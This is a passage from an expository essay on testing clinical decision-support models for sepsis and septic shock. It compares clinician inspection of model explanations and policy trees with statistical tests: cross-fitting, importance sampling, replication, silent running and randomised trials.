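Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

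Something similar could happen with a treatment tree. A doctor tracing the 64-year-old woman with septic shock through the tree looks at her norepinephrine dose and then her lactate, because the tree splits on those. The doctor may then be less likely to notice the woman's dusky fingers. If so, it might help if doctors wrote down their own plan before seeing the recommendation, or if the software flagged unusual patients. Neither remedy requires a more readable model, and both still need testing with clinicians.

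Gambetti and colleagues advise against using lay people to evaluate medical systems. Their objection is partly valid here, because an intensivist knows far more about septic shock than most participants knew about New York property. But people don't need expertise to notice that three bathrooms are unusual for one bedroom, and those who studied the formula were still more likely to be misled.

### Results since 2025

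Newer studies find somewhat more benefit from explanations, but mostly in helping inexperienced clinicians follow good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 patients under three conditions, at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

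| | No AI | AI dose only | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians who saw both the dose and the explanation were significantly more accurate than they had been without AI. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between seeing the dose alone and seeing it with the explanation. Most of the improvement was among junior clinicians. Senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy changed little. Everyone reviewed the same patients repeatedly, so familiarity may also have contributed to the improvement.

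He and colleagues then created faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling which variables went with which effects. Clinicians still saw the AI's recommended dose, and nobody told them that the explanations were faulty. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior clinicians. This is evidence that clinicians react to the content of an explanation, and that a bad one can spoil the benefit of good advice.

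Their reaction may not have been a mistake. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so clinicians would have scored lower if nonsensical reasons had made them less confident. But inspecting a model is supposed to lower a clinician's confidence when its reasons make no sense. The experiment also changed the explanations without making the doses worse, so it did not test whether accurate explanations help clinicians reject bad doses.

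The researchers' normal explanations illustrate a different danger. During development, three experts reviewed them, and the team added constraints until the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from six units to three, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason for a lower dose, which made no medical sense. After the team added a constraint, it became a reason for a higher dose.

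The constraint changed the explanation but not the neural network. If the original explanation had misdescribed the network, the change may have corrected the error. But if the network did lower the dose for that reason, the experts had found a fault and the team then hid it from the clinicians who would use the system. A clinician who sees only the final explanation can't tell which happened.

Evidence from medical imaging also suggests that explanations add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically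 significant. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, describe the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as poorly understood.

### What the experiments leave untested

Defenders of inspection can fairly object that most of these experiments were artificial. The sepsis doctors in the dosing study spent about 80 seconds on each patient and could not watch how the patient responded to treatment. Nine of the 23 participants in the CORONET study spent less than six minutes in total on the ten cases. Doctors might read a model's reasons more carefully when a mistake could harm a real patient, or less carefully at three in the morning with other patients waiting. It is therefore hard to predict whether they would read more or less carefully in practice than they did in these experiments.

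The explanations were also simple, mostly highlighted images or short lists of variables. A clinician who fails to catch an error from such a list might have caught it from a complete tree. None of these experiments showed clinicians a treatment tree with a planted fault, so they don't test the fifth premise for the kind of model that the argument for inspection mainly relies on.

Researchers could run such an experiment by simulating patients for whom they know the better treatment, training a sound tree, and then altering some of its leaves. They could reverse one recommendation, move the threshold for another, and distort a third with an unrecorded confounder. They would randomly assign doctors to see each recommendation alone or with its path through the tree, then count how many sound and unsound recommendations each group accepted.

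The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose doctors accept half of the unsound recommendations when they see no reasons, and seeing the tree lowers this to 40%. Researchers would need about 390 decisions about unsound recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each doctor judged six, each group would need 65 doctors, and probably more because decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble one another.

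The best defence of inspection is that a model can be read more carefully before deployment than at the bedside. An expert panel can spend days on a tree, ask how many patients are in each leaf and argue about the results. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule worked this way, with researchers who could explain the data and no patient waiting for a decision. Experiments in which individual doctors decide within a minute or two are weak evidence about what such a panel would find.

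A panel could question the splenic tree's leaf with only 21 embolised patients, and perhaps remove it, but it couldn't foresee every exception, such as a patient who arrives with peritonitis. The surgeon has to notice those exceptions and override the tree, so her behaviour still matters after the panel has finished. If she knows that experts have approved the tree, she may be less inclined to question it.

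## Tests of a recommendation that do not rely on inspection

Reading a tree can't show how patients would fare under it. Researchers have several other ways to find out, most of which reuse old records, and each leaves something untested:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Value on held-out patients | Whether the benefit persists in patients who did not shape the policy | Whether confounding distorts the estimates |
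| Off-policy evaluation of repeated decisions | How a whole course of treatment might turn out | Confounding, and treatments that doctors rarely gave |
| Replication in another hospital's data | Whether a result depends on one hospital's patients and habits | Errors that both sets of records share |
| Silent running alongside care | Whether the software works on live data, and how often it would change care | Outcomes under the recommendations, and clinicians' reactions |
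| Randomised trial | What happens to patients when clinicians receive the recommendations | Which splits are responsible, and whether the effect holds elsewhere |

### A tree for the second vasopressor

In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, researchers trained a policy tree on 2,415 patients from a Boston hospital. All of them had started norepinephrine within three hours of the onset of shock. The researchers defined three strategies by what doctors added in those three hours: nothing (1,394 patients), vasopressin (683), or epinephrine with or without vasopressin (338). The outcome was death in hospital within 14 days. The tree has two levels of questions:

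| Highest vasopressor dose in the six hours before shock | Second question | Recommendation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 micrograms or less | Aged 60 or under | Norepinephrine alone | 401 |
| 0.16 micrograms or less | Over 60 | Add epinephrine | 792 |
| Above 0.16 micrograms | Mean arterial pressure 57 or below | Add vasopressin | 440 |
| Above 0.16 micrograms | Mean arterial pressure above 57 | Add epinephrine | 782 |

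An intensivist would find much of this sensible. The first split is on the severity of shock, measured by vasopressor dose, which the guideline also uses. The recommendation of epinephrine for older patients is harder to accept. The researchers object that, in a recent meta-analysis, epinephrine caused more heart attacks and poor limb circulation than any other drug in its class.

The definitions of the strategies also matter, and the diagram doesn't show them. Some patients in the epinephrine group received vasopressin too. Patients had to live long enough to receive a second drug, so a death in the first hour usually counted against norepinephrine alone. When the researchers counted only deaths after three hours, epinephrine's estimated advantage over norepinephrine alone fell from 9.66 to 8.68 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

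### Cross-fitting and the optimism gap

On the patients used to build the tree, estimated mortality was 27.87% under its recommendations and 47.31% under the doctors' actual choices. This comparison overstates the tree's benefit, because the algorithm chose the splits and treatments that scored best in those same patients, and some scored well by luck. Suppose three treatments all have a true mortality of 40%, and 50 patients in a leaf received each one. The lowest of the three observed death rates will average about 34%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the lowest rate would appear to save six lives per hundred patients, but 40% of new patients would still die.

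Cross-fitting removes this advantage by scoring patients with trees that they did not help to build:

1. Researchers divide the patients at random into five groups.
2. They train a tree on four of the groups.
3. They estimate mortality under that tree in the fifth group.
4. They repeat this until each group has been the fifth group once, and average the results.

The cross-fitted estimate was 37.89%. The optimism gap of 10.02 points is more than half of the tree's apparent 19.44-point advantage over the doctors. The 95% confidence interval around the first estimate, 18.73% to 32.34%, did not include the cross-fitted figure.

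Adding epinephrine for everyone gave an estimated mortality of 37.01%, 0.88 points lower than the tree's. The paper gives no confidence interval for the tree's cross-fitted value, so this difference doesn't show that the tree is worse. But there is no sign that sorting patients by dose, age and blood pressure improved on treating everyone the same way. The tree recommends epinephrine for 65% of patients, which may account for most of its estimated advantage over the doctors. A clinician who approved the split on severity could not have learned from the diagram how the tree compares with adding epinephrine for everyone.

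The first split was also unstable. When the researchers retrained the tree on resampled data, the most common first variable appeared in that position in only about 20% of the trees. The 37.89% is an average over five trees that may therefore have differed, so the printed tree could do better or worse. Testing the printed tree would require patients whose data were not used to build it.

The death rate for giving everyone epinephrine is 37.01%, lower than the 47.31% for the doctors' practice, although the paper's discussion states that epinephrine for everyone "underperformed". The improvement may well be too good to be true. Cross-fitting can't detect confounding, because all five groups come from the same records.

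### Replication in other hospitals' records

The researchers repeated the analysis, without changing its settings, on 568 patients from a database of American intensive care units. They compared epinephrine with norepinephrine alone, and negative figures mean fewer deaths with epinephrine:

| Patients | Boston, percentage points | Second database, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
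| All | −9.66 | +0.73 (−26.10 to +28.44) |
| Vasopressor dose below 0.25 | −10.87 | −13.72 (−48.24 to +9.47) |
| Vasopressor dose 0.25 or above | −8.28 | +23.76 (−19.44 to +90.52) |
| Aged 65 or over | −16.67 | −4.13 (−38.00 to +25.89) |

Only 71 patients in the second database had received epinephrine, so these estimates are very imprecise. The researchers describe the low-dose result as "directionally consistent", but the second estimate would have favoured epinephrine about half the time even if the drug had no effect. The main text reports no value for the tree in the second database.

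A larger replication would give more precise estimates but could repeat the same bias, because doctors in both sets of hospitals probably add vasopressin mostly for patients who are getting worse. Vasopressin did slightly worse than norepinephrine alone in each database, and the researchers consider this the comparison most exposed to confounding.

### Weighted importance sampling

The tree makes one decision per patient, but the AI Clinician makes a new one every four hours and the OVISS policy every hour. Their developers used weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to patients whose care happened to match the policy. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares such methods to picking those patients out of the records. The weight of patient i is

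wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the treatment the patient received at time t, and sₜ is her recorded condition. The numerator is the probability that the policy would choose that treatment, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. The outcome yᵢ can be either 1 for a death and 0 for survival, or a total reward.

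In a hypothetical set of 100 patient records, doctors departed from the policy at some point in 90, so those records get a weight of zero. Nine of the remaining ten involved a single decision on which doctors were evenly divided, so each has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The last record involved five such decisions in a row, so its weight is 1/0.5⁵ = 32. If three of the nine patients died and the last patient survived, estimated mortality under the policy is 6/50, or 12%. If the last patient had also died, the estimate would be 38/50, or 76%.

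Effective sample size measures how far an estimate depends on a few patients:

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For the invented records, the effective sample size is 50²/1,060, or about 2.4. The estimate is roughly as precise as one from 2.4 equally weighted patients, although the database holds 100.

Effective sample sizes can be just as small in real studies. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports one of 2.46 out of 500 for a model fitted to doctors' own treatment decisions, and cites an earlier study with 3.33 out of 2,531. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, reports 93.6 out of 44,894, or 0.21%, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The hypotension policies of Zhang and colleagues had much larger effective sample sizes, 705 to 785 compared with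 1,000 for current practice, because they chose only among treatments that doctors often gave to similar patients.

Researchers can make the estimate steadier by capping large weights. They can also treat the policy as if it occasionally departed from its own recommendation, so that a patient whose care differed once still counts a little. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) does both. These adjustments add some bias, and the policy evaluated is no longer quite the one that doctors would follow. The denominator of each weight is also an estimate, which in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) came from a second model trained to predict doctors' choices.

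A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a sound result either. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy of never treating critically ill patients could score very well. Suppose doctors treat only the 20 critically ill patients in a group of 100. Twelve of those 20 die, as do four of the 80 untreated patients. A policy of treating nobody matches only the care of the 80, so its estimated mortality is 5%, compared with 16% under actual care. The effective sample size is 80, which is large for a group of 100, but none of those 80 patients was critically ill.

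### Re-evaluations of the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, used weighted importance sampling to conclude that its treatments were on average better than doctors'. In their 2019 reply to Jeter and colleagues, they agreed that the method uses only stretches of care where doctors and the policy agree. It therefore provides little evidence about the recommendations that differ from doctors' decisions, which are the ones that would change a patient's care. They saw no sign that the policy favoured the least sick patients, but acknowledged that the estimate and its confidence interval might be biased.

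In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), a successor, AI Clinician II, scored better than both the doctors and the original under three evaluation methods. The three results are not independent, because all the methods used the same test records and two shared an estimate of how good each patient's condition was. The importance sampling capped weights at ten billion, which would still let one patient outweigh all the others. The 2021 paper on cardiovascular modelling left out off-policy evaluation, citing earlier research that even the best methods may fail to tell obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones.

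Developers often add a simpler test, comparing death rates between patients whose care matched the policy and patients whose care did not. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues did this for steroids in sepsis in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023). In held-out patients, 22.38% of the days when treatment matched the policy belonged to patients who later died, compared with 28.33% of the days when it did not. But the policy recommended no steroids on 62% of days, and doctors have tended to reserve steroids for sicker patients. The lower figure may therefore only reflect that patients whose treatment matched the policy were less ill.

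Bologheanu and colleagues also ranked the policy's variables and concluded that the model was "explainable and valid from a clinical standpoint". One high-ranking variable was protein in the spinal fluid, which doctors rarely measure. The researchers suggest that the model may have used the mere presence of a result as a sign that a patient had a neurological problem.

None of these re-evaluations observed patients whose doctors were following the policy. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still describe most of the data on learned fluid strategies as retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

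### Vasopressin timing, from records to a trial

OVISS, the 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, is also retrospective, though it used records from far more hospitals. Across the validation data, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that their policy's reward would be 31 points higher than that of doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 held-out patients from the original five hospitals, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

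A higher reward score does not necessarily mean that more patients survive. The appraisal site The Bottom Line notes in *OVISS* that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns the same survival score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because each hour alive adds one point and death subtracts 20. It also objects that the method gives too little weight to cases where the policy and the doctors differ, which are probably the difficult ones.

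The link between following the policy and lower mortality depended on some of the researchers' choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the odds ratio for death from 0.81 to 0.91, and its confidence interval then included 1, meaning no effect. The link was also no longer statistically significant when the model made decisions every two hours instead of every hour, or when the parts of the reward had equal weight.

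To check for hidden errors, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether following the policy was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, a distinction no treatment should affect. They found no clear association. This makes some faults in the analysis less likely, but it can't rule out an unrecorded factor that influenced both treatment and survival. They also found that three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, were associated with higher mortality than doctors' decisions. None of the three used a low norepinephrine threshold.

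Kalimouttou and colleagues gave plausible reasons to expect a benefit from early vasopressin, including that septic shock leaves patients short of the body's own vasopressin. Murray and colleagues were more cautious, because the apparent benefit in OVISS was larger than earlier trials would suggest. The randomised VASSPR trial, published in October 2026, has since tested early vasopressin directly, enrolling 3,959 patients at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, according to Infosalus' *Sepsis*. Its two thresholds were 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms, and *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* allowed doctors to depart from them for individual patients.

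| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressin, among patients whose care was likely to differ | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median of the highest vasopressor dose before vasopressin | 0.14 micrograms | 0.34 micrograms |
| Died within 28 days | 31.8% | 33.0% |

HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that the trial found no reduction in mortality. A small benefit remains possible. If the two groups were about the same size, then given sampling error alone, the true effect could be anywhere from about four fewer deaths per hundred patients to two more.

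VASSPR did not test the OVISS policy, which uses many measurements and might time the drug well for each patient. But that policy would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, so little of its supposed benefit can come from selecting a few who need the drug. If starting earlier does little for patients in general, the case for the policy depends on its exact timing, for which there is no trial evidence.

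### Silent running and randomised trials

Before a trial, a hospital can run the software silently on current patients, recording its recommendations without showing them to doctors. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as lactate results that arrive too late or a norepinephrine dose entered in the wrong units. It also shows how much care would change. If the OVISS policy ran silently on 300 patients at the rates seen in its external data, it would recommend vasopressin for about 261, and doctors would start it in about 93. The recommendation would differ from the doctors' decision on whether to give the drug at all in at least 168 cases.

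Clinicians could review some of those cases and find facts that the software lacks, but they still couldn't observe what would have happened under the other treatment.

A randomised trial can provide that comparison by giving doctors access to the recommendations for only some patients. Its result includes the effect of doctors ignoring or misapplying the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 30%, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group, and more if they randomised whole hospitals. If doctors followed only half of the recommendations that differed from their own plans, and this halved the benefit, each group would need about 15,200 patients.

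Developers have run randomised trials of learned recommendations mostly where a bad recommendation does little harm. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* compared messages chosen by an algorithm with messages chosen at random and with simple requests to report one's mood. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 25% across all participants, but the algorithm did not improve results overall. Without the comparison groups, the fall could have been mistaken for an effect of the algorithm. A later analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, suggested a benefit for people with mild depression. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) also used a large randomised trial to test a learned programme for encouraging physical activity.

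Recent studies of drug recommendations have mostly tested them on patient records. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used a retrospective simulation at one hospital to test a training method meant to prevent overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes a system trained on registry data to recommend treatment for a stomach infection, and warns that doctors should not yet use it for patients.

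### Using inspection and testing together

Inspection can stop a policy that a statistical test would pass. Even if importance sampling estimated 5% mortality for a policy of never treating critically ill patients, any intensivist who read the policy would reject it. Inspection takes minutes and exposes nobody to harm, so it makes sense to inspect a policy before testing it on patients.

A recommendation that looks right on inspection can also fail a test. Cross-fitting showed no gain from the septic-shock tree's splits, although the first split looked sensible. The UK-REBOA trial pointed towards harm from a procedure that surgeons had good physiological reasons to think would work.

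Doubts that doctors raise when inspecting a model can also improve a trial. The septic-shock tree recommends epinephrine for many patients over 60, so a trial of it should count heart attacks and damage from poor circulation as well as deaths, and stop early if these become too common. Doctors could list in advance which patients they would refuse to treat as the tree recommends, and the researchers could exclude those patients.

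The cross-fitted results suggest that a trial to test whether the splits help should compare the tree with both usual care and a third group in which doctors add epinephrine for every eligible patient. If the tree were compared only with usual care, the trial might find fewer deaths simply because more patients received epinephrine, even if the splits were worthless.
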